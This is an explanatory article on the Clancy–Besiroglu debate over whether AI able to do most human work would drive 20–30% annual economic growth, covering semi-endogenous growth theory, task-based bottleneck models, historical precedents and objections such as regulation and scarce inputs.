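# "The Great Inflection?": Matt Clancy and Tamay Besiroglu on whether AI would cause explosive economic growth

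## The debate, its terms and the two forecasts

*The Great Inflection?* by Matt Clancy and Tamay Besiroglu is a written debate about what would happen to economic growth if artificial intelligence could do most or all human work. Asterisk Magazine published it in June 2023. Besiroglu argued that the economy would probably grow by about 20% a year or more, roughly ten times the rate of the past century. Clancy also expected AI to speed up growth, but he thought an acceleration on that scale was unlikely.

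Many people who work on AI expect it to change the world drastically once it can do most cognitive work, but many economists doubt this. In a survey cited in the debate, only 20% of economic experts thought that AI developed over the next ten years would affect growth more than the internet did, and 61% were uncertain.

In 2023 Clancy was a research fellow at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving. According to Coefficient Giving's *Matt Clancy* page, he took over its Abundance and Growth Fund in March 2025. He has a doctorate in economics and writes New Things Under the Sun, a running review of academic research on innovation. In 2023 Besiroglu was a research scientist at MIT's computer science and AI laboratory and associate director of Epoch, a research group that tracks trends in AI. By April 2025, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed them, Besiroglu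 and his colleague Ege Erdil had left Epoch to launch Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work.

The text reads like a conversation, but Clancy and Besiroglu argued "in slow motion, in a shared google doc, over a few months," as Clancy told his newsletter's readers in *Does Advanced AI Lead to 10x Faster Economic Growth?* They also performed their own parts for the New Things Under the Sun podcast. The reading takes about an hour, and they then talk for another forty minutes about policy and how their views had evolved.

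Besiroglu defined the AI under debate as far more advanced than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading language model at the time, and able to do most or all of the tasks that people now do. His examples include running a company, including its strategic planning, designing and carrying out scientific experiments, directing films and doing original philosophy. A tool that only makes office workers faster falls outside the debate. In his newsletter, Clancy defines the AI slightly more narrowly, as able to do any *mental* work, which leaves open whether robots can do physical work.

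### Measuring growth

Gross domestic product, or GDP, is the value of all final goods and services an economy produces in a year. GDP per capita is GDP divided by population, and Our World in Data describes it on its *GDP per capita* page as a measure of average income. Gross world product is GDP for the whole world. Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, a study for Open Philanthropy, expresses it as population times average income. Gross world product can therefore rise because people get richer or more numerous, while GDP per capita rises only if output grows faster than population. AI systems that did the work of people would add to output without adding to the population.

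Economists call the inputs to production *factors of production*. The theory Besiroglu relies on has three: capital (machinery, tools and buildings), labor, and ideas. *Compute* is the amount of computation used to train or run an AI system. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* page gives training compute in floating point operations, single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. Compute matters to the growth debate because investors can buy more of it, and Besiroglu thinks advanced AI would turn it into something very like labor.

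Besiroglu defined *explosive growth* as growth at least ten times the yearly rate of the past century, sustained for at least a decade. Clancy put the threshold at 20% a year, since GDP per capita grew by roughly 2% a year over the 20th century. An economy that grows by 20% a year for ten years ends up about 6.2 times its original size. At 2% a year, it ends up only 1.22 times as large and needs about 92 years to grow that much. Clancy, rounding to ninety years, pointed out that this was enough time to get from covered wagons to rocket ships.

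| Growth per year | Size after ten years (start = 1) | Years to double | Years to triple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.2 | 35 | 55 |
| 3% | 1.3 | 23 | 37 |
| 10% | 2.6 | 7 | 12 |
| 20% | 6.2 | 4 | 6 |
| 30% | 13.8 | 3 | 4 |

The definition doesn't specify which growth rate to multiply by ten. Clancy starts from output per person. Total world output has grown faster because the population has grown too. Davidson puts growth in total output at about 3% a year since 1900 and therefore sets the threshold for explosive growth at 30%. The latest figures would not change that much, since the IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update, July 2026* projects world growth of 3.0% for 2026. Besiroglu mixes the two measures at one point, when he speaks of growth of about 20% in gross world product. A few months later, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) used the stricter threshold in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*,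 requiring gross world product to exceed its previous peak by 30% in a year.

As the table shows, an economy that grows 30% a year for a decade ends up more than twice as large as one that grows 20% a year. The choice of threshold probably affects Clancy's forecast more than Besiroglu's, because Clancy thought explosive growth, if it came at all, would most likely be near the bottom of the range, where it could meet a 20% threshold but not a 30% one.

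### The forecasts

Near the start of the debate, Besiroglu said it was about 80% likely that AI able to match people in both generality and ability will arrive this century. He put the chance of explosive growth at 65% if AI then automates the vast majority of human tasks. Clancy put it at "maybe a 10% to 20% chance, depending on how I'm feeling," with most of that probability near the low end of explosive growth.

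The 65% and the 10% to 20% are *conditional* forecasts of how likely explosive growth is if the AI exists. To get an overall forecast, one has to multiply by the chance that the AI arrives. For Besiroglu that gives 0.80 × 0.65, or 52%, provided the AI comes early enough for growth to take off before 2100. He did not make this calculation in the debate, but it fits his later work. He and Erdil put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at "about even," even with the 30% threshold. Clancy gave no probability for the AI. If he accepted Besiroglu's 80%, his overall figure would be 8% to 16%.

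That 80% is open to dispute. Besiroglu took it from earlier forecasting work, including a draft report by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy. Davidson reports that Cotra's draft put the probability of human-level AI by 2100 at 80%, but that his own study, based on analogies with earlier technologies, put it at about 20%. He also notes that Cotra was estimating the arrival of "transformative" AI, which Cotra defined as AI that drives world growth to around 20% to 30% a year. On that definition, the 80% already includes explosive growth, so multiplying it by 65% discounts twice for the doubt that AI would cause it.

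Besiroglu sounded less sure by the end of the debate. After Clancy set out his objections, Besiroglu recommended putting the chance of explosive growth, given the AI, between 25% and 75%. He did not withdraw his 65% estimate, which falls inside that range, and the range reads as advice about how confident anyone should be. Still, it brings the two men closer than their opening numbers suggest, because its low end is only five points above the top of Clancy's range.

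Both also expected AI to raise growth, and Clancy thought this very likely once AI had spread through the economy. If growth rose from 2% to 6% a year and stayed there, incomes would double every twelve years instead of every 35, and Clancy would still have been right that growth did not explode.

The wording of the condition may hide some of the disagreement. Besiroglu's 65% applies to a world in which AI automates the vast majority of tasks. His closing range applies to one in which artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full breadth of human abilities, has merely been developed. Years could pass between AGI's development and that automation, and most of Clancy's doubts concern what might delay AI during that time.

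### The dispute over history

Clancy first objected to using models of economic growth to forecast a tenfold acceleration, which is far from the conditions they were built to explain. Economists simplify heavily when they build these models, and they try to choose simplifications that do no harm under those conditions. The further one takes a model from them, the more likely one of its simplifications is to matter.

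Besiroglu replied that such an acceleration is not so far outside experience. Growth today is much faster than it was before the industrial revolution, roughly 200 years ago, and farming societies probably grew much faster than the hunter-gatherers before them. He called acceleration on about this scale "something of a historical norm." According to Davidson's figures, the world economy took around 3,000 years to double ten thousand years ago and takes about 30 years now, so growth has become perhaps a hundred times faster.

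This is good evidence that growth rates can change, but weaker evidence about how suddenly they can do so. Davidson warns that the early data are very uncertain, and even the most recent of these accelerations was slow by the standards of the debate. Around 1700 the world economy took hundreds of years to double, and its doubling time fell to 20 to 30 years only by 1900. Two or three such episodes in 10,000 years are also weak evidence of a norm.

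Besiroglu's other precedent was the "catch-up growth" of East Asia in the 1960s and 1970s, when economies such as Hong Kong and Singapore grew at double-digit rates. Werker (2012), in *Learning from Double-Digit Growth Experiences*, a briefing for the government of Liberia, found 33 countries that had averaged growth of 10% or more for at least eight years between 1960 and 2010, including Hong Kong from 1960 to 1968 and Singapore from 1962 to 1975. Besiroglu also named China, which fits his dates less well because its run began in 1977, but that run lasted far longer than the others. The World Bank puts China's average growth since 1978 at over 9% a year.

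But 10% is only half of 20%, and Werker measured growth in total output, some of which came from growing populations. The causes are a bigger problem. Natural resource exports, often oil, drove or helped drive 17 of the 33 episodes, and recovery from war contributed to nine. The East Asian economies could also adopt machines and methods that richer countries had already developed, whereas the world as a whole has no richer economy to copy. Still, the episodes show that a society can build factories, move workers and reorganize itself fast enough to sustain 10% growth for years, which makes it harder to dismiss 20% as physically absurd.

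Clancy accepted that growth had accelerated before and had sometimes reached double digits, and he saw this as a good reason to give explosive growth some chance. But he noted that economists do not usually attribute these episodes to a sudden influx of intelligence into the economy, which is what AI is supposed to provide.

Clancy's own precedent was the record of technologies that followed the first industrial revolution. Electrification, a revolution in chemistry and computers each transformed daily life, yet growth in the United States has stayed near 2% a year for more than a century. The economist Charles Jones, whose work Clancy draws on elsewhere in the debate, has since made the same observation. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he describes US growth as stable at roughly 2% for 150 years, though he also thinks it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence would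 speed it up.

A century of steady growth is evidence against the idea, sometimes put forward by AI's admirers, that any sufficiently impressive technology will raise the growth rate. It does not show that the earlier technologies had no effect. Conversable Economist (2026), a blog by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay, suggests that all those inventions may have been needed just to keep growth at 2%. A century is also short compared with the record that Besiroglu appeals to. Davidson points out that growth seems to have slowed for about a thousand years after 1 CE before it picked up again, so an observer in the middle of that period would have been wrong to think that acceleration was over.

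The precedents are therefore consistent with both forecasts, which was nearly all Besiroglu needed from them. He wanted to rule out a very low starting probability so that the arguments for 20% growth would be judged on their merits, and Clancy's 10% to 20% is high enough for that. Clancy then asked why AI would be different, given that electricity and computers had not changed the growth rate. Besiroglu's answer comes from growth theory and depends on AI being able to replace workers, whereas earlier machines only helped them.

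Clancy ended the debate by proposing that the two meet again when GDP per capita has tripled. That would take about six years at 20% annual growth and about 55 at 2%. According to the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Real gross domestic product per capita* series, American output per person in the third quarter of 2026 was 1.8% higher than a year earlier, a pace at which tripling takes about 62 years. A long wait would prove Clancy right only if the AI they had assumed had arrived in the meantime. If the tripling took only six years, growth would have to continue at that rate for four more to meet Besiroglu's definition of explosive growth.

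## Besiroglu's case: AI as labor that can be multiplied

Besiroglu's argument for setting AI apart from electricity and computers starts with a difference between ideas and other goods, which he credits to the Nobel laureate economist Paul Romer. Any number of people can use an idea, such as the Python programming language or the chain rule in calculus, without leaving less of it for others, whereas the more people use a building, the less space each of them has.

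If an economy doubled its capital and labor, it could double its output by setting up a second copy of every factory and office. It would also have twice as many researchers, and every firm could use the extra discoveries, so output would more than double. Economists call this *increasing returns to scale*. Besiroglu argues that AI would turn this into a feedback loop, because the economy could spend its output on more workers as easily as it now spends it on more machines.

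### The growth equations

The theory behind this argument is *semi-endogenous growth theory*, and its simplest version has two equations. The first describes output:

Y = A·K^α·L^(1−α)

Y is output, K is capital, L is labor and A is the stock of ideas, which multiplies whatever the other two produce. The exponent α, often put at about 0.3, measures how much capital contributes. The two exponents add up to one, so doubling K and L while A stays fixed exactly doubles Y. The second equation describes how fast new ideas arrive:

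dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^φ

Here δ is a constant, and a fixed share of workers does research. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help, and it falls below 1 if they duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ measures how much existing ideas help or hinder the search for new ones.

*Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a 2023 literature review by Trammell and Korinek, traces this equation to Romer and Charles Jones. If φ were exactly 1, a constant number of researchers would produce steady exponential growth. Trammell and Korinek infer that φ has been below 1, because the number of researchers has long grown while technology has advanced at a constant or even falling rate. They cite a 2020 study by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, the most extensive on the subject, which puts φ at about −2. A negative value means each discovery makes the next one harder.

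Dividing the second equation by A gives the growth rate of ideas, δ·L^λ·A^(φ−1). With φ below 1, this rate falls as ideas accumulate, unless the number of researchers rises fast enough to offset this. If labor grows at rate n, the two effects balance when ideas grow at λn/(1−φ). With λ at 1 and φ at −2, ideas grow a third as fast as the research workforce. Doubling capital and labor then eventually raises A by about 26%, and output rises to about 2.5 times its old level.

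The growth of ideas therefore depends on n, and if n is zero, growth in output per person eventually fades out. The model is called "semi-endogenous" because research inside the model explains growth, but population growth comes from outside it. Besiroglu thinks this is why growth stayed near 2% in the 20th century. In their later paper, Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that output should grow about 1.5 times as fast as population. Their printed equations give about 2.4 times, since output and capital must grow at the same rate in the long run, but with either figure, output grows slowly if population does.

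But population growth alone doesn't account for the 2%. Trammell and Korinek note that the share of people working in research has also risen dramatically over the past few centuries. Some past growth must have come from that increase, which can't continue forever.

### Letting output buy labor

An economy can invest its output in machines, but it can't simply buy more people. If AI could do all human work, the economy could buy the equivalent of more workers. Besiroglu calls such systems *digital workers* and describes them as "just computations on chips." In the equations, labor (L) would then grow with investment, as capital (K) does, instead of following the birth rate. The effect on growth would depend on whether ideas also advance.

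| What output can buy | Stock of ideas (A) | Long-run growth of output |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | Fixed | Equal to population growth |
| Machines | Rising through human research | Steady, at a rate set by population growth |
| Machines and digital workers | Fixed | Steady, at a rate proportional to A |
| Machines and digital workers | Rising through AI research | Accelerating |

With A fixed, doubling machines and digital workers doubles output, which can be reinvested to double them again, and each doubling takes as long as the last. Raising A produces more output from the same inputs, which leaves more to reinvest and speeds up growth. If the digital workers also do research, A keeps rising, and so does the growth rate. Taken literally, the equations then give infinite output at a finite date. Something would obviously stop the process before then, but Besiroglu said in an interview,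 Hear This Idea's *Tamay Besiroglu on Explosive Growth from AI*, that the model does not specify where.

Erdil and Besiroglu show that the loop continues even as ideas get harder to find, as long as two numbers add up to more than one. The first, λ/(1−φ), measures the returns to research, and they estimate it at 0.32 from Bloom's data. The second measures the returns to scale on everything that money can buy. In the equations above it is exactly 1, well above the 0.68 it must exceed for growth to accelerate. The second number could be lower, though, in an economy short of something that investment cannot produce, such as land.

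Erdil and Besiroglu also worked out how fast the economy could grow without new ideas. Using figures for the American economy, they get a yearly growth rate of about 1,262·s/c^0.7, where s is the share of output invested and c is the cost in dollars of a digital worker. Assuming AI could match the human brain's efficiency, they put c at $15,000 at 2023 chip prices. Investing 20% of output would then produce 30% growth.

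The result is very sensitive to c. A higher estimate of the brain's computing power raises the cost to $150,000, and the economy would then have to invest all of its output to reach 30% growth. In the interview, Besiroglu suggested that a cost of around $100,000 could still allow explosive growth with enough investment, which would be about 75% of output by his formula. The calculation also leaves out robots and assumes almost no wear. If chips and machines lost 30% of their value a year, the required investment would double to 40% of output, a rate that Erdil and Besiroglu say East Asian countries have reached.

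Falling chip prices help his case. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the computing power a dollar buys has grown by 49% a year since 2023. Three years at that rate would cut the cost of the $15,000 worker to about $4,500 and the required investment to about 9% of output. These figures still assume software that can do a person's whole job.

A subtler problem with counting digital workers as people is that they would not be consumers in the same way. When a human population doubles, output can double because twice as many people want the same food and houses. If the added workers are digital, the existing humans would each have to consume far more. Erdil and Besiroglu see "some kernel of truth" in this objection and think it would make explosive growth significantly harder if AI failed to speed up research. But they reply that bringing everyone up to the living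 standards of the richest would multiply output many times without any new technology.

### Population history and earlier machines

Besiroglu cites the economist Michael Kremer's reading of population history as evidence that such a loop can operate. For most of the past, growing more food led to larger populations rather than higher incomes per person. More people had more ideas, better ideas produced more food, and population and output accelerated together. On this reading, AI would restore this older pattern of growth.

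Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge a "reasonable debate" about how reliable the early data are and how well the theory fits them. Some scholars give more weight to culture and institutions. Erdil and Besiroglu treat these accounts as corrections to the main story, but they accept that anyone who takes them seriously should be less sure that adding workers, human or digital, would cause explosive growth.

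Besiroglu also has to explain why the acceleration stopped. In the debate, he points to the biological limits on how fast people can reproduce, and in the interview, to the demographic transition, in which societies stopped turning extra output into extra children and grew richer per person. The second explanation is better, since families in rich countries have far fewer children than biology allows, but neither limit would apply to digital workers.

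This is Besiroglu's answer about electricity and computers. They made workers more productive without replacing them completely, so the supply of workers and researchers still grew only as fast as the population. Trammell and Korinek's review supports the distinction. They find that if AI only made machines more productive, output and wages would rise somewhat, but the shortage of labor would still hold back growth. Whether an invention replaces people therefore matters more than how impressive it is. For example, Erdil and Besiroglu don't expect cheap fusion power to cause explosive growth, but Besiroglu told his interviewer that simulated human brains, or even artificial wombs, might.

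Clancy called this a fair account of the growth models. He agreed that AI makes the feedback loop possible in a way that other technologies do not, which is one reason he doesn't rule out explosive growth. But the models assume AI that can replace workers, and Clancy's main objection is that the economy may take a very long time to reach that point.

### Why automation might be fast

Besiroglu gave several reasons to expect a quick transition. Earlier machines each took over a small part of production, and factories had to reorganize around them at great expense. An AI able to do everything a person can might take over many tasks at once, with fewer changes to the workplace. Engineers also had to invent each earlier machine, and good engineers are scarce, whereas developers can improve AI partly by buying more compute to train it. He concluded that there would be enough compute to automate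 90% of tasks "no more than a few decades" after there was enough for the first 20%.

His figures for the growth of compute are inconsistent. He said that the compute used to train AI systems had doubled every six months over the past decade and had grown "roughly 100-million-fold." Doubling every six months for ten years gives about a millionfold increase, and a 100-millionfold increase would take more than 13 years at that pace. Heim (2023), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, summarizes a paper that Besiroglu co-wrote and gives a 55-millionfold rise over 12 years, which may be the source of the larger figure.

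Newer data support the doubling time. Epoch AI finds that training compute has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, or about 2.7 millionfold in a decade. Compute for the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. Even at that rate, it would grow just under ten millionfold in ten years.

The slip barely affects his conclusion. Besiroglu relied mainly on Tom Davidson's report *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* for the pace of automation. Davidson's earlier study, from 2021, also supplied much of the growth argument. Erdil and Besiroglu write that such studies suggest AI able to automate the whole economy could plausibly need up to about ten billion times as much training compute as the first AI to have a noticeable effect on it. If training compute grew fivefold a year, developers would cross that gap in about 14 years.

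They probably can't keep up that pace, because Epoch AI also finds that training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year, which would multiply them by more than 250,000 in a decade. But Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates from computer vision that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given result every 9 to 16 months. If that trend and the recent fall in chip prices both lasted long enough, together they would close the gap in roughly 18 to 25 years without any increase in spending.

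The step from compute to automating tasks is harder to defend. Estimates of the compute needed to do human work rely heavily on comparisons with the brain, and nobody knows how well those comparisons apply to AI. Automating physical work may also take much more data and research than automating office work. Erdil and Besiroglu consider slow progress in robotics one of the more compelling reasons that explosive growth might not happen.

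Clancy also replied, more bluntly, that even if compute had grown 100-millionfold, that growth had not yet sped up the economy. This is a fair warning against treating compute as a measure of economic progress, and it would apply equally if compute had grown a millionfold. It is consistent with Besiroglu's theory, which predicts explosive growth only once AI can replace workers across most of the economy, something the systems of 2023 could not do. His forecast therefore depended on AI reaching a level of ability that no one had yet seen.

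### The paper with Ege Erdil

In their paper, Erdil and Besiroglu give three possible drivers of explosive growth. Two are the feedback loop through ideas and the rapid growth of a digital workforce. The third is a large one-time rise in output from automating much of the economy within a few decades, which could push growth above the paper's 30% threshold for a while even if people still did some tasks. They consider this third driver the least robust.

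Most of the paper deals with nine objections. For each, Erdil and Besiroglu estimate the chance that it would prevent explosive growth.

| Objection | Chance that it prevents explosive growth | Erdil and Besiroglu's main reply |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | 10–33% | Governments would have to cooperate for decades against strong incentives |
| Scarce land, energy or other inputs | 10–33% | Energy use could grow about a thousandfold, built-up land about a hundredfold |
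| Slow automation | 10–33% | Even a slow transition would probably take only 30 to 40 years |
| AI that people cannot reliably control | 10–33% | It would have to keep a large share of tasks, perhaps 25%, in human hands |
| Growth that statistics fail to capture | 10–33% | Past GDP estimates show little consistent bias |
| Research that proves harder than expected | 1–10% | A growing digital workforce might be enough without it |
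| A preference for human work | 1–10% | It probably covers only 5% to 10% of tasks |
| The record of earlier technologies | 1–10% | They did not replace labor in general |
| Physical limits | 1–10% | The economy is still very far from them |

None of the nine objections looks decisive alone, but together they could be. If they were independent, the chance that all of them fail would be between 9% and 57%, or about 24% using the midpoint of each objection's range. Erdil and Besiroglu give a higher figure because they think the objections are correlated. If AI is very good at solving problems, it will probably find ways around several of the obstacles at once. This is reasonable, but the paper doesn't estimate how strong the correlation is, so a good part of its final probability rests on judgment.

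That final probability is "about as likely as not," which on the paper's scale means 33% to 66%, and it assumes that artificial general intelligence arrives this century. The paper's latest version puts the overall odds, without that assumption, at "about even." Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, a summary written when the paper was new, also uses that phrase but concludes with "perhaps slightly better than even." The change since then is small and, if anything, makes the claim more cautious.

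Erdil and Besiroglu call any probability of explosive growth below 20% "unreasonably low," given AI that can do most or all of the tasks in the economy. Clancy's range only just reaches 20%, even though his threshold for explosive growth is easier to meet.

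## Clancy's case: the tasks that hold back the rest

Clancy's main argument comes from *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a 2019 book chapter by the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. They treat AI as the latest stage of automation that has gone on for at least 200 years, from the spinning jenny to the computer chip. They divide the economy's work into a very large number of tasks and work out what happens to growth as machines take over more of them.

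### The task model

Clancy applied the model to invention. Bringing new technologies into use involves an enormous number of tasks, from developing theories and running experiments to working out how to manufacture the product, and inventors can't skip any of them. When inventors complete all these tasks at the usual pace, the economy grows by 2% a year.

Suppose machines take over half of these tasks and do them almost instantly. If the people who used to do them stay idle, invention goes no faster, because the remaining tasks take as long as before. Clancy compares this to an assembly line with some fast workers and some slow ones. But if the displaced workers retrain, each remaining task gets twice as many people and takes half the time, so the pace of invention doubles.

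Inventions also get harder to find. Clancy assumes that each task needs 1% more hours of work every year to keep the same pace. If machines take over 1% of the tasks each year and the displaced workers move to the rest, each remaining task gets 1% more workers. The two effects cancel out, and growth stays at 2%.

This balance holds only if the 1% refers to tasks that people still do. Clancy makes this explicit in *What if we could automate invention?*, an earlier essay on the same model. If machines took over 1% of the *original* total every year, they would be taking over 2% of the remaining tasks a year after 50 years and 10% a year after 90. With Clancy's other assumptions unchanged, growth would rise to about 2.4% after 50 years and 8% after 90, and people would have no tasks left after 100.

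In a fuller example from the essay, the population grows by 0.7% a year and machines take over 2.3% of the remaining tasks each year, so the number of people working on each remaining task grows by about 3% a year. Technology advances in steps, each needing twice as much work as the last. A step takes 23 years with automation, instead of a century. After 100 years people do only a tenth of the tasks they started with, yet each step still takes 23 years. Growth depends on how fast automation proceeds, not on whether machines already do 1% of the tasks or 99%.

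The exception is 100% automation, when robots do all the inventing. Clancy supposes that each step lets the economy build ten times as many robots. The next step then needs twice the work but has ten times the workers, so it takes a fifth of the time. This is Besiroglu's feedback loop, and it starts only when people have no essential tasks left. Jones put the condition a little more loosely in 2026, writing that faster growth requires automating "the vast majority of the weak links."

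All of this depends on how easily one task can substitute for another, which economists measure with the *elasticity of substitution*. It is zero if more of one input can't make up for any loss of another, and it rises as substitution gets easier. In Clancy's example, machines analyze research data but only people can run the experiments. If much more analysis could make up for fewer experiments, growth could accelerate without machines ever running one. Aghion and colleagues focus on elasticities below one. Above one, accumulating machines makes growth explode without any further automation, which is one reason they consider lower values the natural case.

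Their result fits semi-endogenous growth theory, where ideas grow at λn/(1−φ) and n is the growth rate of the research workforce. If machines take over a share m of the remaining tasks each year and the elasticity is ε, automation raises the growth rate of the effective workforce from n to n + m/(1−ε). With ε at zero, this is Clancy's sum of 0.7% and 2.3%. With ε at 0.5, the same automation would add twice as much, and growth would be faster but still steady.

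### Automating three quarters of the tasks

Besiroglu accepted that bottlenecks exist but thought Clancy was treating them as too strict. In his view, Clancy would have to show that AI can't do many tasks, perhaps 25% or more, not just some. Even then, Besiroglu argued, automating the other 75% could raise output by "one or two orders of magnitude," or ten- to a hundredfold, because digital workers would be plentiful and people could concentrate on the remaining tasks.

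A rough calculation can test this. It is only an illustration, since neither man gave a formula, but it uses the production function that Trammell and Korinek set out for the task model:

Y = (0.75·a^ρ + 0.25·h^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Y is output, a is the work done on each automated task, and h is the work done on each task people still do. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1−ρ). Both a and h start at 1, so output does too. Moving all the workers to the quarter of tasks that people still do raises h to 4, and a can then grow without limit as the economy adds digital workers.

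| Elasticity of substitution | Largest possible rise in output | Yearly growth if spread over 15 years | Yearly growth if spread over a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16-fold | 20% | 2.8% |
| One third | 8-fold | 15% | 2.1% |
| Zero | 4-fold | 10% | 1.4% |

Besiroglu's tenfold rise therefore needs an elasticity of at least 0.4, and his hundredfold rise needs about 0.7. He also made a guess, which he called conservative, that it might take ten times as many digital workers to match the effect of doubling all human inputs. In this formula, that corresponds to an elasticity of about one third, which limits the rise in output to about eightfold, slightly below the range he gave. Trammell and Korinek report that estimates of the elasticity between capital and labor are well below one, but those studies cover broad categories of input and don't establish how well one task replaces another.

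Still, an eightfold rise would be enormous, and whether it counted as explosive growth would depend mostly on how long it took. Output would grow 20% a year if the rise took about eleven years, but only at about the 20th century's pace if it took a century. Besiroglu likewise concluded that Clancy's argument works only if automation takes "on the order of a century." At an elasticity of zero, though, even fast automation could not produce a decade of 20% growth, because output would have to rise 6.2-fold and the ceiling is fourfold.

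Besiroglu added that severe bottlenecks might only delay explosive growth and then make it more sudden, because automating the last tasks would release all the productivity they had been holding back. This fits the formula, in which raising the automated share from 75% to 90% at an elasticity of 0.5 lifts the ceiling from 16-fold to a hundredfold. He also expected investors to target these tasks. If AI did office work cheaply but struggled with physical work, manufacturing and construction would become relatively expensive, so automating them would be more profitable.

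Clancy was describing tasks that produce inventions, however, while Besiroglu was describing tasks that produce output. Automating 75% of production gives a large one-time gain, after which growth falls back, whereas automating 75% of research speeds up the arrival of new ideas. Even in Clancy's strict version, automating that 75% all at once would raise growth from 2% to 8%, and automating 90% would raise it to 20%.

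That rate would not last, because faster invention uses up the easier discoveries sooner. If research gets 1% harder for every 2% of growth, as Clancy's numbers imply, growth would fall from 20% to 10% within ten years and average about 15%. That falls slightly short of Besiroglu's definition of explosive growth, so Clancy's case depends heavily on automation being gradual.

### The record of past automation

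Clancy expected automation to be gradual because it always has been. Machines replaced dockworkers who unloaded ships by hand, workers on assembly lines, and the human "computers" who did calculations with pen and paper. Firms could in principle build as many of these machines as they liked, and the displaced workers moved to other work. Growth stayed steady anyway, and Clancy asked why automating cognitive work should be different.

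Clancy made the same point about investment. Rising wages have made automation more profitable, a richer economy spends far more on research, and machines have freed up much human brainpower. If directing effort at bottlenecks were enough to speed up growth, it should have done so already. Clancy thought this suggested that Besiroglu's model was "missing something important."

The historical record fits the task model well, but steady automation in the past doesn't show that the future rate will be steady. The table gives growth of 1.4% to 2.8% when automating three quarters of the tasks takes a century, which is close to actual growth in the United States. Automating the same share in 15 years would produce very different growth. Besiroglu agreed that explosive growth "most likely requires accelerating or full automation," and his argument about compute was meant to show why AI would bring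 one or the other.

He also considered that people might keep finding new tasks as fast as machines took over the old ones. He called this coherent but unlikely, because he saw no reason why AI that could do almost everything would be unable to do the new tasks.

### "A billion little bottlenecks"

Besiroglu asked Clancy why he was so confident that automation would not speed up enough, and Clancy listed many practical obstacles. He expected "a billion little bottlenecks" to slow the rate at which AI took over tasks, and thought he was probably missing many that only people in each industry would know about.

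Clancy first argued that most tasks involve doing something in the physical world, and that robots able to do them may not arrive on schedule. He added that some industries might run short of a crucial raw material, perhaps rare earth metals. Besiroglu replied that a resource could hold back growth only if the economy depended on it, even very advanced technology couldn't provide a substitute, and formidable efforts couldn't raise the supply by, say, ten times. He didn't know whether rare earths met these conditions, but he considered the argument weak without evidence that they did.

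This is a good test for a single material that could stop the whole economy, but it works less well against Clancy's claim that different industries would run into different shortages. It also doesn't address the doubt about robots, which Besiroglu answered with his argument that high prices would attract investment.

Data could be scarce as well. Many jobs depend on knowledge that nobody has written down, and even if people cooperated, an AI with a robot body might have to learn them at the pace of a human apprentice. Ramani and Wang, a journalist and an AI researcher who collected arguments of this kind in a 2023 essay, found in their own jobs that experts often knew answers they had never bothered to record. Besiroglu didn't reply to this point directly. One answer would be that developers could copy the software of a single trained robot, so slow learning would delay the first robot plumber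 by years but wouldn't delay the ones after it.

Clancy's most varied examples were of time as a constraint. Crops need a season to grow, and audiences have only so many hours to watch films. Researchers must wait for diseases to progress, for social programs to take effect, and for engineers to build and launch rockets, some of which explode.

Besiroglu replied to this point in much more detail. He imagined an economy that put a thousand times more thought into research, a figure he meant only as an illustration. Engineers could launch tens or hundreds of rocket designs at once, instead of launching one, studying the explosion and trying again a year later. This would be wasteful, and they could not use the results of one design to refine the next, but a rich economy short of time might gladly pay for it. Researchers could also design each experiment to yield more information. AI could replace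 some experiments with physics simulations, or predict which drugs were toxic before a trial began.

These answers are more convincing for rockets and computer chips than for medicine. A hundred parallel trials of a treatment that takes five years to work still take five years. The simulation argument is the strongest because it challenges the task model's central assumption. If computation can replace experiments, experiments are no longer essential in Clancy's sense, and partial automation could achieve much more. Computation can probably replace experiments far more often in some fields than in others. Clancy thought human tasks were an important bottleneck in a large part of innovation.

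In other industries, customers want a person to do the work. They can listen to the best recordings ever made but still go to live concerts, and many prefer to learn in a classroom. Voters may insist that humans make the final decisions in politics and the courts. Besiroglu did not address this in his reply, though he and Erdil later estimated that such preferences apply to only a small share of tasks.

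Regulation took up more of the discussion. In the United States, carmakers usually have to sell through dealers, builders need planning permission, and drug companies must run clinical trials. Doctors, lawyers, plumbers and cosmetologists need licenses. Clancy expected governments to adapt these rules eventually, but through slow and messy democratic politics.

Besiroglu thought regulation might well hold growth down, but he wasn't confident that it would. He said the cost of training a given AI system was falling by about 60% a year. At that rate, a training run that cost $100 million would cost about $10,000 a decade later, and governments could restrict it only with surveillance on a possibly unprecedented scale. This is a strong argument about stopping people from building AI, but it has little bearing on rules about using it, since a hospital can't employ an unlicensed doctor however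 cheap the doctor is to train.

Besiroglu argued that the pressure to change or evade such rules would grow with the potential gains. He acknowledged that regulation had arguably slowed nuclear energy and human genetic manipulation, but said AI might raise output by many orders of magnitude. He also raised the darker possibility that the people who profited from AI might end up writing the rules. If human labor lost most of its value, workers would lose political power, while AI could help suppress protests and data center owners could build far from cities.

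The last item on Clancy's list was competition in which one side's gain is another's loss. Political parties, rival advertisers and companies fighting over patents could all buy more intelligence without gaining an advantage over each other. Besiroglu had no answer to this in the debate. Such contests could absorb a lot of AI without adding much to output, but they would have to take up a large part of the economy to prevent explosive growth on their own.

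### Why fast sectors shrink

Clancy didn't think any one of these bottlenecks would be enough to prevent explosive growth. He expected them to add up, with materials limiting one industry, time another and regulation a third. He also expected some industries to avoid them all and make explosive progress. But if people didn't want vastly more of those industries' products, the products would become cheap and "no longer count for much of GDP."

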